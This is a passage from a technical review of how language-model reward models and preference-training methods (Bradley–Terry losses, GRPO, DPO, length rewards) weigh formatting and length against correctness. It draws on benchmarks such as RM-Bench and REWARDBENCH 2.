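| Plain loss | 107% | 107% | 107% |
| Drop "slightly better" pairs | 0% | 107% | 107% |
| Scaled loss | 78% | 98% | 107% |
| Margin loss | 78% | 88% | 92% |

If raters grade their style-based preferences as slight, dropping those pairs removes the problem and scaling reduces it, but neither changes anything if raters grade the response they prefer as much better.

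The margin loss prevents the reversal in every column, which is surprising because all pairs in the last column have the same margin. The explanation is in how the pushes on the correctness weight balance. If the wrong answer with all three features scored at least as high as the plain correct one, pairs of those two answers, which make up an eighth of mixed pairs, would each push the correctness weight up by at least $0.8\,\sigma(m)$ on average. The other seven eighths can push it down by at most 0.1 each. These pushes can balance only if $0.8\,\sigma(m) \le 0.7$, so any margin on mixed pairs above $\log 7 \approx 1.95$ rules the reversal out. This limit assumes that raters are 90% reliable and would change if they were more or less so.

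But margins also stretch the whole scale of scores. One style feature adds 1.4 to the score under the plain loss. Under the margin loss it adds 2.2, 3.1 or 4.0, depending on the column, and under the scaled loss 0.7, 1.1 or 1.4. A developer who trains a policy on these scores with the same penalty for drifting would therefore reward formatting more after adding margins, even when raters had called the formatting only slightly better. Rescaling the scores would undo this, but it would also weaken the reward for correctness. Under the scaled loss, pairs decided by style lose influence when raters grade them low. Under the margin loss, they lose influence only relative to correctness, because the score for correctness grows faster than the score for style.

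### How strongly do raters prefer a style?

Everything in the table depends on how raters grade their style choices, and there is little evidence on how they do this. NVIDIA's guidelines allowed any of the three grades for two correct responses that differ only in presentation. Under these guidelines, a wall of text paired with a clean table could get the same grade as a right answer paired with a wrong one.

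Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of new helpfulness pairs they had graded "significantly better", 67.5% of those graded "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" or unsure. If annotators had usually broken near-ties by choosing the longer or more formatted response, the model should have learned the pattern easily, because length and formatting are easy to detect. Agreement of 54.7% is what would result if the model could predict about 9% of these choices and the rest were coin flips. So a consistent taste for one style probably doesn't decide many pairs in the lowest grade, though it could still be common in the higher grades, where dropping and scaling don't help. This evidence is indirect and weak, since annotators may have had different tastes that cancelled out, and the small margins put less pressure on the model to fit these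 pairs.

HelpSteer2 could be used to measure directly whether choices made for clarity or length tend to be slight, because annotators wrote down their reasons as well as giving scores and grades. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort these reasons, and 61.4% concerned correctness or completeness, 30.3% coherence or clarity, and 23.6% length. Only 5.9% concerned qualities such as friendliness or humour. The published analysis doesn't break these figures down by strength of preference.

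Someone could do this with the released data by taking the pairs with equal correctness scores, selecting those whose justifications mention only presentation, and counting how many received each grade. Written reasons aren't fully reliable, as Slovic's interviews about the two typists showed, but the count would at least indicate which column of the table is closest to real data.

### Choosing pairs by their reward gap

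Human grades are expensive, so some developers measure preference strength with a reward model instead. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins based on the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes several methods related to DPO that use reward gaps in their updates. Other developers use reward model scores to choose the pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

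A large gap between two responses can come from style rather than quality. If a reward model's scores depend partly on formatting, so does its confidence about which of two correct responses is better, and a margin based on that confidence is largest where the formatting differs most.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses makes this worse on easy prompts. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and a developer samples five solutions. All five are correct with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. When they are, the highest score in the additive model goes to the solution with the most favoured style and the lowest to the one with the least favoured, so the rule picks the pair that differs most in style and labels it a clear preference. With 32 samples, as in the translation experiment, all are correct only 3% of the time, so the rule usually pairs a correct solution with a wrong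 one, provided that correctness outweighs style in the scores. But it tends to pick the best-formatted correct solution and the worst-formatted wrong one, so style and correctness favour the same solution and the next model has less evidence to tell them apart.

This procedure produced some widely used data. The Skywork collection of Liu and colleagues has about 82,000 pairs, nearly 60,000 of them from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. For each Magpie prompt, a reward model scored five responses, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected ones. Half of the Magpie pairs in Skywork answer mathematics problems, where a developer could have checked the answers, but the labels rest on the scores. When selecting from Magpie, Liu and colleagues favoured pairs with a high average score, which a pair of well-presented correct solutions is likely to have.

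## Do trained reward models rank equally correct answers by style?

A reward model should give nearly equal scores to two responses that people consider equally good, but the scores often differ. When researchers change only the presentation of a response, the version with lists or bold text usually scores higher. The tests behind these findings control for different things, and none compares two presentations of an answer that anyone had checked for correctness.

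### Pairs that people called ties

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. For HelpSteer2, the researchers obtained the individual helpfulness scores behind 12,000 pairs, including those that NVIDIA had left out because annotators disagreed. They counted a one-point difference between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

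After excluding pairs with no preference stronger than slight, the researchers found that annotators picked opposite winners in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these disagreements and noted the causes. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table omits disputes over refusals.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
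| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors contributed to at most a quarter of cases. So when people disagree about a pair, they are usually not disagreeing about correctness. They also want different styles. On a question about gold and silver necklaces, one annotator prefers six numbered considerations and another prefers a 53-word answer. A reward model that gives each response a single score has to rank one of these answers above the other.

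Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly reward models favor one response over the other in a pair. They trained several models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they computed the model's predicted chance that a rater would prefer the response it scored higher. They averaged this chance separately over pairs with an agreed preference, where nobody rejected the majority's choice, and pairs that most annotators had called ties. They ran the same test on a larger public reward model from Skywork.

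| Reward model and test data | Agreed preferences | Ties | Gap on ties relative to agreed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Trained on every label, MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Skywork 27B, MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 70% |
| Trained on majority labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 64% |
| Trained on every label, HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 56% |

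The last column is approximate because it converts the average chances back into reward gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula. It suggests that these models' reward gap between two responses that people found equal is about half to two thirds as large as the gap between two responses that people clearly ranked. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label makes the model less confident about everything, but only slightly reduces the relative gap on ties.

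These chances can't fall below 0.5, because they always refer to the response with the higher score. Even if a model's gaps on tied pairs were pure noise, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.9, the figure would be 0.66. The result therefore doesn't show that style produces the gaps. To show that, the comparison would have to report whether the longer or better-formatted response usually scored higher, and it doesn't separate the pairs that way.

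The test also leaves out pairs that annotators decided by style, which are the most relevant here, because they don't count as ties. And the two answers in a tie may both be bad.

Model judges that are allowed to declare a tie show a similar pattern. Given a widely used judging prompt, a model judge named a winner in 43% of ties and 73% of agreed preferences in MultiPref, and in 52% of ties and 65% of agreed preferences in HelpSteer2.

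Ordinary reward models score the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagree, often over length or format, as when they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps could identify the pairs on which annotators significantly disagreed. They measured the chance that a contested pair is rated as more contested than an uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A version that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences just as accurately.

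### Several right answers to one question

Nobody knows which responses in human ties were correct, but the Ties part of REWARDBENCH 2 gives each of its 102 handwritten prompts a set of right answers and a set of wrong ones. One prompt, for example, asks for a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues score a model partly on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

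Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5 and 4, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 1. The model passes both tests because both correct answers score above the wrong one, and the gap between "red" and "green" (1) is smaller than the gap between "green" and "brown" (3). If "green" scored only 2, the ranking would still be right, but the gap between the two correct answers (3) would be larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (1).

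The same rule would be a demanding test of style. In the earlier worked example, right answers with all three style features outscore plain right answers by $3b$, and the plain right answer outscores the fully formatted wrong one by $a - 3b$. The ranking is correct when $a > 3b$, but the second condition, that the first gap be smaller than the second, requires $a > 6b$. When a quarter of the training pairs are equally correct, the fit has $a = 2.53$ and $3b = 1.64$, so the gaps are 1.64 and 0.89. The model therefore fails the second condition even though it still scores every right answer above every wrong one.

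Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 90.6 for LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter judge. Skywork's newest 8B model had the best average on the whole benchmark but scored only 81.2 on Ties. Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models. These show how much the Ties score depends on the starting model and the training data. The table gives the Ties score of the best overall model for each combination.

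| Starting model | Tulu preferences | Skywork preferences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (before preference training) | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

On the same combined data, Qwen scores 27 points higher than Tulu. With a high learning rate, the Tulu model's score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three, while with lower rates it rose slightly. So a large spread among right answers can also depend on the model and its training settings, not only on the raters' preferences.

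More recent comparisons tend not to report Ties scores separately. The main results in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, give each model one overall score for REWARDBENCH 2, which combines Ties with factuality, mathematics and three other subjects. An overall score can hide differences on Ties. LMUnit's average was 3.6 points below that of Skywork's model, but its Ties score was 9.4 points higher.

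The Ties subset measures whether a reward model makes arbitrary distinctions between right answers, and style is only one possible cause of these. "Red" and "green" differ in content, and a model might score "red" higher merely because people name it more often. Even a perfect Ties score would therefore be little evidence of how a model treats headings or bold text.

*Beyond the Binary* has a similar limitation. Its three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between their estimates and the reward model's predictions was 0.802 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for the 106 with several. But 34 of the 44 single-answer prompts came from datasets the model had trained on, compared with 66 of the 106 others. For prompts from those datasets, the correlations were 0.835 and 0.691, a difference that could be due to chance in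 samples of this size.

This split doesn't separate equally correct pairs from mixed ones, because a prompt with one correct answer can also have two correct responses, as the vacuum-cleaner problem does. The paper's other split is closer to the subject, since it separates out 26 pairs whose responses the annotators judged to be paraphrases of each other. The model's predicted share of raters was off by an average of 0.18 for these pairs and 0.24 for the rest, so small changes in wording, at least, didn't make its predictions much worse.

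### The same content in a different style

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can change one feature of a response and measure how the score changes. People voting on a website compare whichever two responses it shows them, so analysts can only adjust for style afterwards.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separately varied length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write a response to each, then a version with more of the feature. Because rewriting can have other effects, such as making a text smoother, they then had GPT-4o rewrite the altered version to reverse the change. They compared the two rewritten texts so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

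The four reward models tested were all trained on the Skywork collection. They scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and across all five features the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more than people did.

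For lists, though, the models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, and models and people favoured lists about equally often. People therefore share the models' preference for lists, the clearest style effect in the study. A developer who wants the score to measure correctness may still find this preference unwelcome.

Some of the rewrites change content as well as style. In the paper's example for structure, a sentence about three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same benefits. In the example for length, the longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes of daily exercise and a claim about cortisol. A preference for that version could be a preference for more information, and the new claims would need to be checked. Vagueness isn't a matter of style, because a vague answer contains less information. Only the result for lists comes close to measuring style alone,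 and since the questions were open-ended, nobody had established that both versions were correct.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models probably exaggerate patterns in their training data.

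The step from 65.5% to 89.5% is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks. Under Bradley–Terry, preferring lists 65.5% of the time corresponds to a style weight of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this weight would score every list version 0.64 higher than its plain twin and rank the list first in 100% of the rewritten pairs, because its scores don't vary from one reading to the next as people's choices do. To show exaggeration, one would have to compare the reward gap with 0.64, and the share of wins doesn't measure that gap.

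The paper also describes the training labels as human, but most of them came from a reward model's scores. Part of the 65.5% may reflect a preference for lists that the new reward model learned from the older one.

Training labels can change how much weight reward models give to style. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. The average difference between how often the models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. For lists, where the models had matched people well, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. But the altered responses had already been rejected and may have been worse in substance, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labels on equally good responses.

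### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models favor style over substance. Each prompt has a good response and a bad one. In mathematics and code, these are usually a right answer and a wrong one. Each response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text). Comparing every version of the good response with every version of the bad one gives nine comparisons. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the benchmark contains about 1,330 such cases.

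In three of the nine comparisons, both responses have the same style, and accuracy on these is called normal accuracy. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the good response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the bad response does. A model that ignored style would score the same on all of them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that high easy accuracy with low hard accuracy is a sign that a model uses length or Markdown as a cue.

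The overall score hides this sign because it averages the three. If the chance of ranking a pair correctly is $\sigma(1.5 + d)$, where $d$ is how many steps more elaborate the good response is, then easy accuracy is 94%, normal accuracy 82% and hard accuracy 54%, for an average of 77%. A second model that ignored style could score 77% in all three comparisons and look identical to the first on a leaderboard, but only the second would be safe to use where wrong answers are well presented.

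Recent papers often print only the combined score for each subject. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, report these results, among others:

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHTDIFF 8B | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM 8B | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
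| ArmoRM 8B | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
| SteerLM 70B | 56.4 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 52.5 |

Only ArmoRM and SteerLM are reward models in the sense that they score each response. The other three write out a comparison before naming a winner. The general-purpose judges in the full comparison date from 2024, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Small differences also shouldn't be given much weight, since the reward model Eurus scores 65.9 overall in this paper and 69.0 in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

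RM-Bench's overall score may mostly reflect general ability. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models and found a correlation of 0.98 between RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, which doesn't vary style systematically. A few very poor models that they had trained on reversed labels inflate this correlation. Even so, a developer who wants to know about style needs the hard and easy figures separately.

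*RIGHTDIFF* addresses the problem by structuring the judge's reasoning. The model first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decoration count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The model then bases its criteria only on the material differences. This should help on RM-Bench, where the good and bad responses differ in substance. If two correct solutions differed only in layout, however, every difference would be immaterial, and the model would still have to pick a winner without any basis from the method for choosing.

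RM-Bench's standard scoring also pairs every good response with a bad one, so it doesn't show how reward models rank two correct responses. But its data could be used to test this, because the three versions of a correct mathematics solution (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown) form three pairs in which both responses are correct. The detailed version probably adds explanation to the concise one, so they differ in more than style, but adding Markdown to the detailed version should change little except the formatting. Anyone with a reward model could use the public data to measure how much the Markdown adds to the score and compare that with the gap between right and wrong solutions.

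### How few labels it takes

A reward model can acquire a strong preference for a format from very few pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first tested existing models on responses with and without a given pattern. Responses with bold text won at least 95% of comparisons under all four open models, including one judge that writes critiques and one that compares responses in pairs. The models differed widely on other patterns. Lists won between 50.5% and 93.5% of the time, and emojis between 15% and 97%. One model therefore strongly favored responses without emojis, so reward models do not all favor decoration.

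For the main experiment, they removed every UltraFeedback pair in which either response contained one of the patterns, which left about 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had a list or bold text and the rejected one didn't, and trained a reward model on the mixture. They measured how often the model preferred the response with the pattern on a separate test set.

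| Added pairs | Lists win, after adding list pairs | Bold text wins, after adding bold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (250 pairs) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% (1,000 pairs) | 79.5% | not reported |

A hundred added pairs could do this because none of the 71,600 original pairs contained a list. In the additive model from earlier, the original pairs therefore had no effect on the weight for lists, and the added pairs alone determined it. Ordinary preference data contains thousands of pairs in which one response has a list, and the plain response wins in many of them. A few hundred biased labels would have much less effect there.

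The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a general preference for a format from labels that consistently favor it, without relying on a broader pattern in the data. In theory, the same thing happens when raters choose between equally correct responses by style. However, the researchers chose the labels in this experiment themselves and didn't check whether the paired responses were equally correct.

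### Where the preference comes from

These tests show that presentation changes reward scores, often by enough to decide a comparison between responses with similar content. None of them traces the effect to training pairs in which both responses are equally correct. *From Lists to Emojis* comes closest because it changes the training data, but it varies the number of biased labels, not the share of equally correct pairs. The other tests examine models that are already trained, whose style preferences could have several causes.

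The preference could come from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in which the correct one tends to be better formatted. It could also come from raters who miss errors, or from labels produced by an earlier reward model with the same preference.

Some of the preference may come from the starting model rather than the labels. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own starting model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do, even when the training data is the same. If a language model habitually writes with headings, a reward model built from it could start out favouring headings. The 57.5% for bold text in the first row of the last table might be an example, since no training pair contained bold text. But with 200 test responses, it is only about two standard errors above an even split.

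An experiment could separate these causes by changing only the share of equal-correctness pairs. Researchers would collect correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems with known answers, and prepare a plain and a formatted version of each. They would build 10,000 mixed pairs, with the correct solution being the formatted one exactly as often as the incorrect solution, so that formatting would not predict correctness. They would then add 0, 3,333, 10,000 or 30,000 equal-correctness pairs, for a share of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The same raters would label every pair and mark which solutions they believed to be correct.

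More pairs also mean more training, so each of the larger datasets needs a control dataset with the same pairs of equally correct responses, labeled at random. If the preference for formatting grows with the raters' labels but not with random ones, the raters' choices on those pairs caused the increase.

A test for style preference should measure the reward gap between plain and formatted versions of new correct solutions, divided by the average gap between correct and incorrect solutions. The division is needed because more training can increase all the reward gaps. Win rates wouldn't show how strong the preference is, since even a tiny style weight can produce a win rate near 100%. Counting how often a formatted incorrect solution outscores a plain correct one would also be useful.

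If raters add up correctness and style, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the ratio should stay about the same at every share. If they look at correctness first and use style to break ties, the ratio should rise with the share, as in the worked example. Any preference for formatting at a share of zero must have another source, such as errors the raters missed or the starting model. The raters' marks would reveal missed errors, and the researchers could check the starting model's effect by repeating the experiment with a different one. A model judge could label the 40,000 pairs cheaply, but the result would reflect that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

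## What happens when a language model is trained on this signal?

The weight a reward model gives to style affects users only after developers train a policy on its scores. Suppose a policy writes four solutions to the vacuum-cleaner problem, and all four reach the correct answer, 18. A verifier gives each of them a reward of 1. A reward model might give them 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, adding a tenth of a point for full sentences, another for headings and another for bold text. Some training methods magnify these small differences.

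### Four correct solutions in one group

One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) writes the comparison and a simplified version of the update as

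$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. $A_i$ is the response's advantage. If it is positive, the update favours a higher probability for that response, and if it is negative, a lower one. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so training reinforces the headings along with the arithmetic.

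With the verifier, all four rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero.) *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier is right. For example, if a policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only correct responses.

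The reward model's scores have a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.112. The lowest-scoring solution is 0.15 below the mean, so its advantage is $-0.15/0.112 \approx -1.34$. The first row of the table gives all four advantages. In the second row, the scores are ten times further apart, and in the third, a wrong answer replaces the plainest solution.

| Group | Reward-model scores | Advantages |
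|---|---|---|
| Four correct solutions | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Four correct solutions, scores further apart | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| One wrong and three correct solutions | −1.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | −1.73, 0.50, 0.58, 0.65 |

The first two rows have identical advantages because multiplying all the differences by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the overall size of the score differences. Whenever the scores differ, the squared advantages average 1, so a group that differs only in style affects the policy about as strongly as a group that contains an error.

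In the third row, correctness varies as well as style. The wrong answer raises the standard deviation to about 1.39, so bold text, which still adds 0.1 to the score, adds only 0.07 to the advantage. In the first row it adds 0.89, about twelve times as much. If most groups contain only correct responses, a reward model could therefore weight correctness far above style and still train a policy mostly on style.

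Small differences between scores can also be noise, which GRPO magnifies too. Noise favours headings on some prompts and plain text on others, so its effects largely cancel out over many prompts, while a consistent bonus for headings keeps pushing the model towards using them.

According to *Checking the Checkers*, a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first row would then run from −0.15 to 0.15, while the wrong answer in the third row would get −2.4. Training would still favor the same style, but far more weakly. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose responses all have the same reward. This removes all-correct groups when the rewards come from a verifier. It wouldn't remove them when the rewards come from a reward model, whose scores are almost never exactly equal, unless the developer also ran a verifier and filtered on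 its results.

### Accuracy gains from pairs of correct solutions

The four solutions above differ only in style. Solutions to harder problems often differ in method too, and a policy might become more accurate by learning from those differences.

The most direct test uses the four sets of pairs that Lee and colleagues built from 3,500 mathematics problems. They sampled all the solutions from one model, Nemotron-4B, and used each set to train a larger one, Nemotron-8B, with DPO. Nemotron-8B's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the set. Pairs with a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one gave the best result, and pairs of two incorrect solutions gave the worst. Pairs of two correct solutions fell in between, raising accuracy by at least 0.8 points, and accuracy rose even when the incorrect solution in a pair was labelled as preferred.

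Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learned came from the quality of the reasoning, since the final answers made so little difference. If that is right, pairs of correct responses can teach more than style, at least when the responses are long reasoning traces.

Lee and colleagues don't, however, give a rule for deciding which of two correct solutions to label as chosen. If they picked at random, the labels favoured no method on average, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned a better method from them. Another possible explanation for the gain is that they kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which could raise all four scores a little whatever the labels were. Training on the same both-correct pairs with the labels swapped would help to settle this, because an equal gain would mean that the preference itself wasn't what helped.

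The choice of problems also matters. A problem can supply all four kinds of pair only if the model solved it at least twice and failed it at least twice, so the pairs in this experiment came from problems that were still difficult for the model that wrote the solutions. In ordinary data, many both-correct pairs come from prompts that a model nearly always gets right, and there may be little to learn about method from them.

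On tests in science and other subjects outside the training data, the sets ranked slightly differently. Training on the two sets whose rejected solutions were incorrect gave accuracies of 57.3% and 57.1%, only about half a point higher than training on both-correct pairs (56.7%) or on pairs that preferred an incorrect solution to a correct one (56.6%). Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

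Their second experiment tests reasoning quality more directly. They paired solutions from a model with 32 billion parameters with solutions from one with 3 billion, and a judge model rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities. They then trained on the pairs with the largest differences in each quality. Training on only 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics tests and 2.3 on the harder ones. Choosing pairs by step coherence, meaning that each step follows logically from the one before, improved accuracy most consistently.

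But this experiment, which measured something close to method, didn't hold correctness fixed. On one standard mathematics test, the larger model is right 92.6% of the time and the smaller one 61.0%, so a good share of the pairs probably had one right answer and one wrong one, and a difference in coherence often goes with a difference in correctness. The first experiment controlled for correctness but didn't measure method. Pairs of correct responses therefore plausibly contain useful information about method, but nobody has measured it cleanly.

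*CoME* (2026) describes a method for training agents that ranks correct responses by their reasoning. The policy writes several reasoning traces for each action. If all of them lead to the correct action, the method labels the trace with the highest-rated reasoning as chosen and one with invalid intermediate steps as rejected. A verifier that checked only the action would reward both traces equally, so training would reinforce the invalid reasoning as well as the valid reasoning.

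### Training for brevity

Developers have also used pairs of correct responses to teach a chosen feature of style, such as brevity. Models that reason at length before answering can use thousands of tokens on an easy problem, and shorter correct solutions take less compute to produce. For these pairs, the developer rather than a rater decides which solution is preferred.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO training in which the shortest correct solution to a problem is the chosen response. The rejected responses are longer wrong solutions and correct solutions at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. The shorter solution is therefore preferred in every pair, including those where both solutions are correct.

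The other way adds a length reward during reinforcement learning. If the sampled responses to a problem have lengths between $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, a correct response of length $\ell_i$ receives

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives the same amount or zero, whichever is lower, so a wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. Moonshot AI multiplies this reward by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

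Like GRPO, this formula can give small differences within a group as much weight as large ones. Correct solutions of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens receive length rewards of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, and so do solutions of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Moonshot AI's training method subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread, but the length formula has already scaled a 30-token difference to the full range of length rewards.

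The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with an average of 3,272 tokens per response. Reinforcement learning used tokens more efficiently than DPO. The version of Kimi k1.5 that reasons at length scored 77.5% on the same competition. The scores were much closer on MATH-500, an easier test, at 94.6% for the short version and 96.2% for the long one. The gap on AIME can't all come from the preference for short correct solutions, because Moonshot AI also cut the maximum response length during this phase, which penalises some correct solutions for running over. Still, the gap suggests that hard problems sometimes need the extra tokens.

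Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem, kept only the problems for which all 16 were correct, and labelled the shortest solution as chosen and the longest as rejected, so both solutions in every pair were correct. They tried several training methods, including DPO and their own, LCPO, which scores a response by the log-odds of its average token probability and needs no reference model. LCPO used about 800 training samples and 50 training steps.

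For comparison, they trained with LCPO on problems the model sometimes solved, and on problems it got wrong all 16 times. The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters on two mathematics tests.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| DPO, all 16 correct | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
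| LCPO, all 16 correct | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |
| LCPO, some correct | 91.8% | 2,468 | 92.7% | 1,068 |
| LCPO, none correct | 92.0% | 3,130 | 92.5% | 1,364 |

Training changed response length a great deal but hardly changed accuracy. This is close to what the additive score predicts, since equal-correctness pairs change only its style weights. The last row also fits this prediction, since training on pairs of two wrong solutions still shortened responses without making them less accurate. The reduction was smaller, probably because the chosen solutions in those pairs were longer, averaging 3,681 tokens compared with 2,232 for the problems the model always solved.

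Training on a few hundred pairs of correct mathematics solutions also changed how the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote about other subjects. Its responses became 55% shorter on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 53% shorter on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on MMLU and rose by 3.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Developers wanted the shorter responses, but a rater's liking for headings could presumably spread to other subjects in the same way.

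Accuracy changed more on some harder tests. On AIME 2024 it fell from 51.5% to 48.8%, a drop of less than one problem out of 30. Across six mathematics tests, accuracy fell by about a third of a percentage point on average, while responses became 54% shorter.

*ChainPrune* (2026) reports greater harm, with reasoning getting worse when DPO and a related method, SimPO, trained a model to prefer the shorter response. Its analysis starts from the fact that both methods' losses depend only on the difference between the two responses. Suppose the chosen solution starts with a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one with −120. If training moves them to −110 and −150, the gap has doubled and the loss has improved, but the chosen solution has become less likely. This can easily happen with two correct solutions, because they share so much of their text. In one of the paper's examples, both solutions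 to an exponential equation make the same transformations in the same order and differ only in how they describe them, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

The two findings may be compatible. Hong and colleagues trained only briefly, and they also warn that DPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

Length in these solutions also reflects more than style. A longer trace may include a second check or an abandoned approach, which are part of the method, or it may be longer because the model didn't know how to proceed. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared correct and incorrect responses to the same problems and found the incorrect ones longer by about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for another. Hong and colleagues argue that long traces are correlated with errors but don't cause them, since models do more trial and error on problems they find hard.

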